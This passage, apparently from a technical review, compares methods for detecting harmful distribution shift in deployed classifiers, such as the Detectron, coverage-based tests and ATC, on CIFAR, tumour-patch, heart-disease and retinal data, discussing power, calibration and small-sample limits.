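To check that the copies behave as intended, Ginsberg and colleagues trained up to ten of them on windows of 50 images, using CIFAR-10 as the source and CIFAR-10.1 as the target. The deployed model was 87% accurate on the source and 77% accurate on the target. Over 100 runs, the copies disagreed with the deployed model more often on target images than on source images, whatever the number of copies, and they kept their accuracy on source data.

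The copies also tended to contradict the model where it was wrong. As Ginsberg and colleagues added copies, accuracy rose on the images that no copy had contradicted, in both source and target windows. This suggests that after an alarm, a person could label the contradicted inputs first.

The test's power depends heavily on how long the copies are trained. In another experiment, with windows of 100 images, disagreement grew faster on target images than on source images. After 10 training batches, the disagreement rate already separated shifted from unshifted windows almost perfectly. The gap between the average rates was widest at about 50 batches. With much longer training, the rates were close to 100% in both kinds of window, so the test had no power. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping no later than when the rate on source windows reaches about 50%.

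They also argue that the Detectron should ignore shifts that the model can handle. To illustrate this, they trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. Its accuracy was nearly the same at every angle from −5 to 85 degrees, including angles absent from the training data. Copies trained on the same rotations should learn the same tolerance, so it would be hard to train them to disagree with the model at, say, 30 degrees. However, the experiment measured only the network's accuracy, not whether the Detectron flags a shift at those angles.

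### When the model class is too simple or too flexible

The copies belong to the same class of models as f, so the test depends on what that class can express. Ginsberg and colleagues give an example with points in a plane, where the true boundary between two classes is a quadratic curve but the classifiers are linear. Every line that fits the training points gives the same answers on the shifted points, so the Detectron finds no disagreement, even though f may be wrong there. They call such a model class underspecified and describe this failure as unavoidable. They add that a model this simple would often do poorly on source data too, so people would be less likely to deploy it.

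Copies with quadratic boundaries can contradict the model only on points far from the training data, while copies with cubic or more flexible boundaries can also contradict it on nearby points. More flexible boundaries therefore make the test more sensitive, but some of the additional alarms may be for harmless shifts.

In the extreme case, a constrained disagreement classifier becomes a domain classifier. A network that can distinguish window inputs from source inputs can keep f's predictions on the source inputs, and so stay accurate on P, while contradicting f everywhere on Q. The difference it uses could be harmless, such as a trace left by a scanner's new image compression. Starting from f and training only briefly probably makes this outcome less likely, but the definition still allows it.

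*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) makes a similar objection. It finds that the Detectron has high power against harmful shifts, but it also constructs a case in which the deployed model remains correct on the new data while another boundary that fits the source data equally well gives different answers. The Detectron would raise an alarm even though accuracy had not fallen. Ginsberg and colleagues' formal definition of harm allows this, because it counts a shift as harmful if some models that do well on P are more likely to disagree with each other on Q than on P. Such disagreement is a reason to check the model, since it means the source data don't determine the answers, but the model may still be right.

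### Data, computing time and other practical limits

The Detectron needs labelled source data every time it tests a window, because each retrained copy of the classifier has to stay accurate on that data. A hospital that buys a tumour classifier without its training data can't run the test, though it could still test the classifier's outputs against a reference set of its own. The user also has to be able to retrain the model, so the test doesn't work with software that returns only predictions.

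Calibration requires training up to 500 copies for each window size, and every new window requires up to five more. A decision-tree model for the heart-disease records takes less than 5 seconds to train, so calibration should take well under an hour. The tumour classifier needs much more computation, which Ginsberg and colleagues reduced by using a random 50,000 of the 302,436 source patches in each pass. With up to ten passes per copy, calibration could still mean processing 250 million patches. The user also has to repeat calibration after updating the model.

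The method applies only to classification. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest that a version for regression could train copies to make numerical predictions as far as possible from the model's, but they leave this to future work. Their slides also list faster computation and methods for label shift and concept shift as open problems.

An alarm can also disadvantage the people whose data triggered it. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, the Detectron quickly raised an alarm on photographs of people with darker skin. They warn that if hospitals respond to such alarms only by withholding a model, the affected patients may receive worse care. Collecting more varied training data would address the cause.

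### Later versions

Other researchers have used disagreement for a different purpose or produced the classifiers differently. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement to monitor whether a deployed model's error has risen. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, generate the classifiers instead of training each one separately.

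Their method starts with a generative model, trained on the saved weights of many networks, that turns random noise into the weights of a working classifier. To test a window, they fine-tune the generator so that its networks have a low loss on the Detectron's objective, with high accuracy on source data and many contradictions on the window. They fine-tune a second generator on a source window of the same size and compare the two sets of networks by disagreement rate or entropy.

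In theory, this fine-tuning can only change how often the generator produces each network and can't add networks it would never have produced. That should make it harder to memorise a window, because the generator learned from networks trained on ordinary source data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, fine-tuning changed the networks' source accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Saragih and colleagues report that their method had higher power than the Detectron in most of their comparisons, but their Detectron results are far below the original ones. With 50 CIFAR-10.1 images, their method detected 53% of shifts and the Detectron's disagreement test detected 10%, compared with 83% in the original Detectron paper. With 50 tumour patches, their method detected 68% and the disagreement test detected 50%, compared with 96% in the original paper. A weaker base model may explain part of the gap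 between the two papers' Detectron results on CIFAR-10, where the generated networks had an accuracy of only about 61%.

The new method's results are also erratic. Its entropy test detected every shift with 10 tumour patches, none with 20 and 24% with 50, although more data should make detection easier. The reported standard errors imply only about 10 to 25 runs for each result. Even with so few runs, chance alone doesn't explain such large swings, but smaller differences are unreliable. The thresholds may have been unstable, or the fine-tuning may have worked differently at each window size. Saragih and colleagues also varied the weight λ, which the original paper had described as needing no tuning.

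## How the detectors compare on 10 to 100 samples

Ginsberg and colleagues compared the Detectron with seven other tests on three natural shifts. The first two, described earlier, are from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 and from the three original hospitals' tumour patches to the fifth hospital's, where their classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 81%. In the third, a model that predicts heart disease from nine facts about a patient, such as age and chest pain, is trained on patients in Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. For each shift, they drew 100 random windows of 10, 20 and 50 inputs from the target and counted the alarms at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

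Three of the seven tests have not been mentioned yet. Two use a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. One of these checks whether the networks disagree more often on the window, and the other checks whether the entropy of their predictions has changed. The third, the Mahalanobis test, measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes.

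| Detector | CIFAR-10.1: 10 | 20 | 50 | Tumour patches: 10 | 20 | 50 | Heart disease: 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | 7% | 5% | 12% | 16% | 38% | 87% | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis | 5% | 3% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 89% | 11% | 36% | 66% |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 40% | 74% | 10% | 11% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| Ensemble, entropy | 33% | 52% | 68% | 14% | 26% | 82% | 13% | 32% | 64% |
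| Classifier two-sample test | 3% | 4% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 59% | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Deep kernel | 24% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 62% | 69% | 9% | 12% | 27% |
| H-divergence | 2% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 23% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 54% | 83% | 97% | 100% | 96% | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 56% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 45% | 88% | 100% |

*Power at a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, by window size, from Ginsberg and colleagues.*

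The Detectron's lead is widest on the tumour patches, where it detected 97% of the shifts with ten patches, compared with 42% for the deep kernel and at most 16% for any other test. On the heart-disease records, the classifier two-sample test detected 98% of the shifts with 50 patients, although it is reputed to need large samples. That was well above the rate for the Detectron's disagreement version and about level with its entropy version. In runs with intermediate window sizes, the classifier test caught up with the Detectron at 40 patients. The ensembles, BBSD and the Mahalanobis test caught up at 100.

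On CIFAR-10.1, four of the tests never detected the shift more than 12% of the time. Its photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10, so a domain classifier can find little difference with only 50 images. The ensembles did far better than BBSD, although both use the outputs of similar networks. One reason may be that BBSD spreads its test over ten class probabilities, while the entropy test reduces each image to one number.

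Ginsberg and colleagues also tested Projection Norm on CIFAR-10.1. This method estimates a model's error on unlabelled inputs by training a second model on the first one's predictions and measuring how far the second model's weights are from a reference model's. It detected 11% of shifts with 10 images and 39% with 50, and needed about 500 to detect 99%.

### What each detector had to work with

The tests received different information. Each of the Detectron's copies trained on the labelled source data and the window. BBSD and the Mahalanobis test used a single, already trained classifier and a reference set of 1,000 images or, for heart disease, 120 patients. The ensembles had five networks, or ten for heart disease, all trained on the labelled source data.

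The classifier two-sample test started from the deployed model's weights with a new output layer. With a window of ten, it kept half for testing, which left only five new images for training. It used accuracy as its statistic, which usually gives less power than probability scores.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the deep kernel using the code that Liu and colleagues had published. The autoencoders for H-divergence did badly at first, so they consulted the method's inventors and pretrained the networks on source images before fitting them to the window. Power stayed low, which they attribute to the noise in training such networks on few images.

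The ensemble is the fairest comparison for the Detectron on images. It uses the same architecture and labels, and differs mainly in that its members aren't trained to disagree with the deployed model. On CIFAR-10.1, the entropy version of the Detectron beat the ensemble's entropy test by only 2 percentage points with 10 images and 4 with 20. The standard error of such a difference is about 7 points, so these results are no evidence that training for disagreement helps with so few images. It clearly helped with 50 images, where the gap was 24 points, and on the tumour patches, where the gap was 83 points with only 10.

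The heart disease results are harder to compare because the tests used different kinds of model. The Detectron and the classifier test used boosted decision trees, while all the others used a small neural network. The trees' AUROC for predicting disease fell from 0.88 to 0.70 after the shift, and the network's fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The classifier test is therefore the only one that can be compared with the Detectron on the same kind of model. The Detectron's entropy version beat it by 30 points with 10 patients, 37 with 20 and 2 with 50.

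The table also omits an ordinary MMD test on the deployed network's embeddings. This test needs no training, and with ten images it did nearly as well as the best detector in the ImageNet comparison described below.

### How precise the figures are

With 100 windows per result, each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points, not counting error in the threshold. The Detectron's threshold came from 100 calibration windows, so its real false-alarm rate could easily be between 2.6% and 10.2%, as calculated earlier. All 100 test windows share this threshold, so the error doesn't average out. If the statistic is roughly normal, a test with 35% power at a 5% false-alarm rate would have 25% power at 2.6% and 50% at 10.2%. The Detectron's 35% with ten CIFAR-10.1 images is therefore much less certain than the standard error alone implies, but no plausible threshold error could explain its lead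 on the tumour patches.

On CIFAR-10.1, the Detectron's entropy version had 35%, 56% and 92% power in windows of 10, 20 and 50 images. These figures are close to the 35%, 56% and 88% expected from a test of a known score that moves by 0.4 standard deviations. By the formula 6.18/d², where d is the shift in standard deviations, a shift of this size takes about 39 images to detect with 80% power. So even the best test in the table needs several dozen inputs to detect a subtle shift like CIFAR-10.1.

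The deep kernel shows the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10.1, where its power fell from 24% to 10% to 5% as the windows grew. More data should not make a working test worse, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the total drop is more than four standard errors. The 5% is believable, because Liu and colleagues used about a thousand test images for their result on the same pair of datasets. The 24% is more suspect, but it would make sense if the test's real false-alarm rate in windows of ten was far above 5%. In that case, its 42% on ten tumour patches, the best result of any competitor there, may also be too high.

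Ginsberg and colleagues also had the advantage of seeing how the copies behaved on the shifted data when choosing how long to train them. A hospital installing the detector would have to choose the training time using source data alone.

### Coverage-based detection on ImageNet

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested coverage-based detection on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used three pretrained networks, 49,000 source images and windows of 10 to 1,000 images, and repeated the experiments on 15 random splits of the data. Of the 18 shifts, 16 altered the images and two replaced them with other natural photographs. The table gives the AUROC for one network, ResNet50.

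| Detector | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| KS, class probabilities | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| KS, embeddings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| MMD, class probabilities | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| MMD, embeddings | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
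| t-test, average entropy | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

*AUROC by window size with ResNet50, from Bar-Shalom and colleagues. A score of 0.5 is chance. MMD used at most 1,000 source images.*

Coverage did best in windows of 20 to 200 images, and KS tests on the class probabilities matched it at 500. With ten images, coverage only slightly outperformed MMD on embeddings, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues don't mark the difference as statistically significant. Its lead at ten images was larger with the other two networks. It scored 0.89 with a small vision transformer, compared with 0.69 for the next best method, and 0.80 with MobileNetV3, compared with 0.75.

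Their other measure, the false-alarm rate at the cut-off that catches 95% of shifted windows, ranks the methods differently at ten images. With ResNet50, coverage had the highest false-alarm rate, 84%, while the others ranged from 56% to 72%. With 20 images, coverage had clearly the lowest rate, 30%. With ten images, none of these detectors could catch 95% of shifted windows without raising false alarms more than half the time.

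The averages also hide large differences between shifts. Bar-Shalom and colleagues give separate results for four of them.

| Shift | Coverage | KS, class probabilities | MMD, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight adversarial change | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Zooming out to 90% | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Objects from outside the 1,000 classes (ImageNet-O) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

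*AUROC with ten images and ResNet50.*

Coverage did best on the two altered sets, although the adversarial change lowered accuracy by only 5 percentage points and the zoom by only 2. Comparing embeddings did much better on unfamiliar objects, perhaps because the network can be fairly confident about an unfamiliar object even though the object's features are unusual. Most of the 18 shifts altered familiar images, so the overall average favours a detector that is good at detecting those changes. If more of the shifts had been new kinds of object, MMD on embeddings could well have come first at ten images.

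The results for single shifts are imprecise. If each of the 15 splits supplied one shifted and one unshifted window, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.11. Some values are hard to explain even with that much error. For the zoomed images, MMD on embeddings scored 0.57 with windows of 10 but 0.18 with windows of 1,000. A score of 0.18 means the test usually rated the altered images as closer to the source data than the unaltered images were.

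It is also unclear how much of coverage's advantage comes from the coverage bounds and how much from using a single score, the entropy of the prediction. The KS baseline tests 1,000 class probabilities, and the smallest of 1,000 p-values is often small by chance. The t-test does use the entropy alone, but it compares only averages. On the adversarial images with windows of 1,000, it scored 0.64 while coverage scored 1.00, apparently because the average entropy hardly changed even though its distribution did. A KS test on the entropy alone could detect such a change and would have been the most informative baseline, but it was not tested.

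### Why AUROC and power can't be compared directly

With ten inputs, coverage has an AUROC of 0.78 on ImageNet, and the Detectron has 35% power on CIFAR-10.1. These figures don't show that coverage is the better detector, because AUROC and power measure different things. A detector that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5 but a power of only 5%. AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would raise false alarms most of the time.

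There is a conversion for one simple case. Suppose the test statistic is normal with the same spread for shifted and unshifted windows, and the shift moves its mean by δ standard deviations. Then

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2) and power at 5% = Φ(δ − 1.645).

An AUROC of 0.78 corresponds to δ = 1.09 and a power of 29%, and an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a power of 75%. The Detectron's 35% power corresponds to an AUROC of 0.81, so an AUROC of 0.78 and a power of 35% may describe detectors of similar strength.

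The conversion fails when a benchmark mixes easy and hard shifts. Suppose a detector always catches half of the shifts and does no better than chance on the rest. Its average AUROC is 0.75 and its average power is 52.5%, but the formula gives 24%. The ImageNet results mix shifts in this way, since every method scored almost perfectly on ImageNet-A, so their power can't be recovered from the average AUROC. Even with the same measure, the two papers' results would not be comparable, because they used different images, networks and shifts. Neither paper tested the other's detector.

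### Checks by other researchers

Both comparisons come from the inventors of the winning method, who know best how to tune it and may spend less effort on its competitors. Results from other groups are therefore valuable, but those for the Detectron are mixed. Saragih and colleagues measured far lower power for its disagreement test than the original paper did, but they were also promoting a rival method.

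*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* uses the same testing procedure on heart-disease records and reports more power with its new loss than with the original one. This result is encouraging for detectors based on disagreement, but the paper compares two ways of training the same detector, so it gives little evidence of how the Detectron ranks against BBSD or a classifier test.

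H-divergence also scored low in other researchers' tests with much larger samples. When Zhao and Cao compared CIFAR-10 with its corrupted version using 1,000 images per sample, the power of H-divergence stayed between 12% and 20% with all four networks they tried. Its scores of 2% to 5% on CIFAR-10.1 with windows of 10 to 50 are therefore unlikely to be just the result of a careless set-up. The low score for BBSD on heart disease is also plausible, since Nguyen and colleagues still missed about a fifth of such shifts with 128 patients when they ran BBSD on class probabilities.

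Neither of the two main comparisons includes text. The 2026 benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues does, but it uses windows of 128, so it doesn't cover samples of 10 or 20 documents. The rankings for images may not carry over to text. A language model's embeddings may separate two topics after a few documents, while the outputs of a model that only classifies tone might not change at all.

### Tests on retinal photographs

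Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared three existing detectors in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from several hospitals in California and a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They simulated shifts by restricting the target data to one group, such as patients with other eye diseases or images of only adequate quality.

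The comparison included a domain classifier, a deep kernel, and KS tests on the grading network's outputs (a form of BBSD). The first two were trained on separate images before testing a window. The table shows their power after training on 1,000 images from each distribution.

| Shift and detector | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases, classifier | 36% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
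| Other eye diseases, classifier on small images | 17% | 45% | 64% | 94% | 100% |
| Other eye diseases, deep kernel on small images | 11% | 31% | 26% | 40% | 100% |
| Lower image quality, classifier | 14% | 29% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Lower image quality, classifier on small images | 7% | 14% | 23% | 45% | 98% |
| Lower image quality, deep kernel on small images | 8% | 11% | 12% | 15% | 42% |

*Power at a 5% false-alarm rate, by the number of test images from each distribution, from Koch and colleagues. Small images are 96 pixels wide instead of 512.*

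The classifier test did better than the deep kernel on both shifts, which contradicts the earlier results of Liu and colleagues. Koch and colleagues suspect that classifiers are easier to train well because researchers have so much experience with them. Image size explains only part of the difference, since the classifier usually still did better on small images.

The size of the network seems to matter more. The classifier was a ResNet-50, while the deep kernel used a much shallower network. With a similarly shallow network, the classifier's power to detect the shift in image quality fell from 100% to 18% with 500 test images, below the deep kernel's 42%. So the experiment supports using a strong network, but it doesn't show that classification is a better test statistic than a kernel.

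The image counts in the columns for 10 to 100 images also exclude the 1,000 images from the target distribution that the detector had already seen. The Detectron's results with ten inputs use only those ten. Training on earlier deployment images is reasonable for checking whether a known change is still present. It is less useful on the first day at a new hospital, or when a scanner develops a fault overnight, because the classifier has never seen the change it has to find.

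The KS tests on the grading network's outputs (BBSD) need no deployment images for training. They were weaker on most shifts, but with 100 images they detected every shift towards patients with other eye diseases, presumably because those diseases affect the network's grades. They also detected a switch to images too poor to interpret with about 50 images. The classifier test needed about as many test images for that shift, plus 100 images from each distribution for training. When a shift affects the model's outputs, BBSD can therefore need fewer images in total, even if a trained classifier has more power on the same test images.

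Detecting changes that are hard to see in the images required far more data. Doctors can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, for example. When the target contained only women, the classifier test had 79% power with 500 test images, but only after training on 30,000. With 1,000 training images, it did no better than chance at any window size.

A hospital that records each patient's sex could detect this shift from six patients. About 60% of the source images came from women, so without a shift, the probability that six different patients are all women is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, which is low enough for a one-sided test at the 5% level. By the same calculation, nine patients would be enough to detect a shift towards only Latin American patients, who made up about 70% of the source data, while the classifier test needed about 2,000 training images and 500 test images for nearly perfect detection.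 Koch and colleagues point out that the relevant attributes are often unknown or unrecorded, in which case the images may be the only data available. When such records exist, it makes sense to test them first.

Koch and colleagues also measured false alarm rates by running the tests on two samples from the source, and found them close to 5%. Their power figures are therefore easier to trust than results that rely on a nominal rate.

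All of these experiments used windows drawn at random from a large pool, so the inputs in a window varied more than they would in practice. The retinal dataset has about four images per patient, so ten consecutive images at a clinic might come from only two or three people. Power may therefore be lower in deployment than in the tables, and false alarms may be more frequent unless the calibration windows are grouped by patient in the same way.

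## Finding out whether a shift harms the model

The comparisons so far count every detected shift as a success, including shifts that leave the model as accurate as before. Most users want to know about harmful shifts, the ones that lower the deployed model's accuracy. A more powerful test can be worse for them because it also detects more harmless shifts. Suppose a new batch of glass slides moves the tumour classifier's average confidence by 0.05 standard deviations without affecting its accuracy. A one-sided test at the 5% level reports this shift in 8% of windows of 20 patches, barely above its false-alarm rate. With windows of 10,000, it raises this needless alarm almost every time.

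An obvious shift can be harmless too, so ignoring small shifts doesn't solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues found an example in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. Their source images showed the objects at angles from 0 to 175 degrees, and their target images at angles from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected a clear difference between the two sets, and correctly found none when the researchers shuffled the angles. But the new angles did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, perhaps because many of the objects look similar from the front and back.

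### Labelling the most unusual inputs

Rabanser and colleagues propose a check for whether a shift is harmful, or "malignant" in their terms. A domain classifier ranks the new inputs by how confidently it assigns them to the target data. An expert labels the top-ranked inputs, and the user compares the deployed model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on source data and decides how large a drop is worrying.

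The check classed a medium amount of rotation, movement and enlargement of MNIST digits as harmful, and the model's true accuracy did fall. It classed the difference between MNIST's original training and test images as harmless. Rabanser and colleagues report that approximating the target accuracy well takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than inputs, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. Ten seems optimistic, because if the true accuracy is 90%, an estimate from ten random labels has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 100 labels.

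Checking the inputs that a domain classifier ranks as most unusual can help identify what has gone wrong, but it can greatly overstate the model's overall error rate because those inputs are not a random sample. Suppose a tenth of the patches come from a new scanner, and the model is wrong on 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 15%, but if the classifier ranks the new scanner's patches first, the error rate among the top-ranked patches will be about 60%. Unusual inputs may also be harder for the model even when nothing has shifted, so it would be fairer to compare this error rate with the rate on the most unusual inputs in a window of source data.

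The ranking is doubtful when the window is small. The domain classifier in "Failing Loudly" rarely detected a shift with 20 images, so its ranking of those images is probably not much better than random. Labeling the whole window is simpler.

### What 20 labels can show

Suppose the tumour classifier is wrong on 10% of source patches, and a pathologist labels 20 random patches from the new hospital. If the error rate hasn't changed, the expected number of errors is 2, and the probability of 5 or more is 4.3%. Raising an alarm at 5 or more errors therefore keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%. If the error rate has risen to 30%, the probability of an alarm (the power) is 76%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of labels.

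| Labels | Errors needed for an alarm | False-alarm rate | Power if 20% are wrong | Power if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 12% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 37% | 76% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 56% | 96% |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0% | 87% | over 99.9% |

*Binomial probabilities for a model with a known error rate of 10% on source data.*

The number of unlabelled patches needed to detect the same shift depends on how much the classifier's confidence changes. A test of average confidence needs the 25 patches calculated earlier if the average falls by half a standard deviation, but no number is enough if confidence doesn't change. The power of the labelled test depends only on the error rates.

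Labels don't always reduce the number of inputs needed, though. In Ginsberg and colleagues' experiments, the error rate rose from 13% to 23% on CIFAR-10.1. A test using labels would need about 80 images to detect that rise with 80% power, while the Detectron's entropy version had 92% power with 50 unlabelled images. On the tumour patches, where the error rate rose from 7% to 19%, the labelled test would need about 40 patches for 80% power, while the Detectron had 97% power with ten. A change in the inputs can be much easier to detect than the drop in accuracy that comes with it, but a labelled test measures accuracy directly.

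One can combine the two by labelling inputs only after an unlabelled test raises an alarm. A harmless shift like the one in COIL-100 may set off the unlabelled test every time, but 20 labels on fresh inputs would wrongly confirm it as harmful in only 4.3% of cases. However, a low error count does not rule out harm. Even if the model gets all 20 inputs right, its error rate could be as high as 14%, since a model with that error rate gets 20 in a row right about 5% of the time.

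### Why label-free estimates need an assumption

A stricter criterion for tumour changes the labels but not the patches, so no method can estimate its effect from unlabelled patches alone. Suppose the classifier was right on 90% of patches, and the new criterion changes the label on 15% of patches, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. Its accuracy falls to 75%. Any method that uses only unlabelled data must give the same estimate, on average, under both criteria, so its average estimate is wrong by at least 7.5 percentage points under one of them.

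Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Even someone who knows the labelled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between input and label. They also show that knowing the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, without knowing which, is not enough.

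For example, suppose half the patients in the source data have pneumonia. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of those patients and 20% of the others. The classifier predicts pneumonia whenever there is a shadow, so it is right 85% of the time. Later, the share of X-rays with a shadow rises from 55% to 76%. Label shift and covariate shift could both cause this rise, and the unlabelled X-rays would be the same in either case. If it is label shift, 80% of patients now have pneumonia and accuracy has risen to 88%. If it is covariate shift, pneumonia is as common as before among patients with a shadow and among those without one, and accuracy has fallen to 83.5%.

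Every method below therefore relies on some assumption about how errors relate to things that unlabelled data can reveal.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a classifier's error rate on new data. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the error rate on source data. It then uses the share of new inputs below the same threshold as the estimated error rate on the new data. If the tumour classifier is wrong on 10% of source patches, ATC sets the threshold so that 10% of source patches fall below it. If 6 of 20 new patches fall below that threshold, the estimated error rate is 30%.

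ATC assumes only that the share of inputs below the threshold still equals the share the classifier gets wrong after the shift, even if they aren't the same inputs. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple model with two features, one that determines the label and one that tends to accompany it, when the shift changes only how often the second feature accompanies the label. If the shift also narrows the range of the first feature, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

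The table compares ATC with two older estimates. One uses the average top probability as the accuracy. The other trains two networks separately on the same data and uses their disagreement rate as the error rate.

| Target data | Average confidence | Two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
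| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

*Average error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points, from Garg and colleagues. They first rescaled the networks' confidence on source data. ATC here uses entropy as its score.*

ATC did well on the natural shifts but badly on Living-17 and Nonliving-26, where each class is a broad category and the target contains subgroups that don't occur in the training data. This kind of shift is likely when a classifier is used in a new place, and an error of 11 or 18 points is large enough to hide serious harm.

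These results describe whole datasets. In a window of 20 inputs with a true error rate of 30%, chance alone gives the ATC estimate a standard error of 10 points, even if its assumption holds exactly. Under that assumption, an ATC test that raises an alarm when 5 or more inputs fall below the threshold performs like the labelled test, with a 4.3% false-alarm rate and 76% power, but doesn't need a pathologist to label the inputs. The test misses mistakes that the classifier remains confident in.

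Ginsberg and colleagues left ATC out of their comparison because they consider it conceptually identical to BBSD for detecting shift. The two could perform quite differently on small windows, since BBSD tests every class probability and ATC produces a single count. ATC is closer to coverage-based detection with one threshold.

### Bounding the error with a second classifier

An estimate that is accurate on average can still be too optimistic about a particular shift. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023, *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*) instead look for an upper limit on the error rate. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the two classifiers' disagreement rate on target inputs minus their disagreement rate on source inputs.

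The idea comes from treating the true labelling rule as if it were another classifier. The model's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with that rule, so the rise in error from source to target is exactly the discrepancy between the model and the rule. Nobody chose the true rule to make the model look bad, whereas the critic's training has that as its aim. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's. For m source inputs and n target inputs, the error rate on the target is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

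source error + critic's discrepancy + √[(m + 4n) ln(1/δ) / (2mn)].

Suppose the source error is 10%, and the critic contradicts the model on 3% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. The first two terms give 10 + 25 − 3 = 32%. The last term allows for chance. With δ = 1% and unlimited source data, it adds 5 points for 1,000 target inputs, 15 points for 100 and 34 points for 20. The limit with 20 inputs would therefore be 66%. The critic also has to be trained on separate target inputs from those used to measure its discrepancy, so a window of 20 would leave fewer than 20 for the formula. Some of the shifts that Rosenfeld and Garg tested had only 68 target images, and they attribute the very loose bounds on those shifts to the last term.

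The critic is deliberately simple. It draws flat boundaries using either the network's internal features or its logits, the raw class scores it converts to probabilities. A more flexible critic could contradict the model on almost any unfamiliar input, which would push the bound close to 100%. If the critic is too simple, it may miss ways the true rule contradicts the model, and the bound can fail. The table shows this trade-off across 11 image benchmarks.

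| Method | Average gap from the true error rate | Shifts where the true error was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic on logits, without the term for chance | 8.3 points | 76% |

*Results from Rosenfeld and Garg for networks without domain-adversarial training.*

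ATC's estimates were the closest on average, but they underestimated the error on 70% of shifts, by an average of 8.4 points. The bounds almost always held, but they were much higher than the actual error. A hospital that must not deploy a failing model might accept such overestimates, but with a small window it would reject nearly every model.

The assumption is least plausible after domain-adversarial training, which adjusts a network until its features can no longer be used to tell whether an input came from the source or the target. A critic that uses those features can hardly produce different outputs for the two, so its discrepancy will be small even if the model makes many errors. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure, and for these networks the bound from logits held for only 75% of shifts.

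### Monitors that aim at lost accuracy

Krishnan's research group, which also developed the Detectron, uses disagreement differently in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. Its monitor, D3M, is Bayesian, so it works with a probability distribution over possible models instead of a single one. Unlike the Detectron, D3M needs no training data once the model is in use, so a hospital could run it without access to another hospital's patient data. The group proves that, under certain assumptions, D3M rarely raises an alarm when a shift leaves performance intact and reliably detects shifts that lower it. In experiments on images and health records, D3M's power varied more from run to run, and the researchers had to search more widely for suitable settings before deployment.

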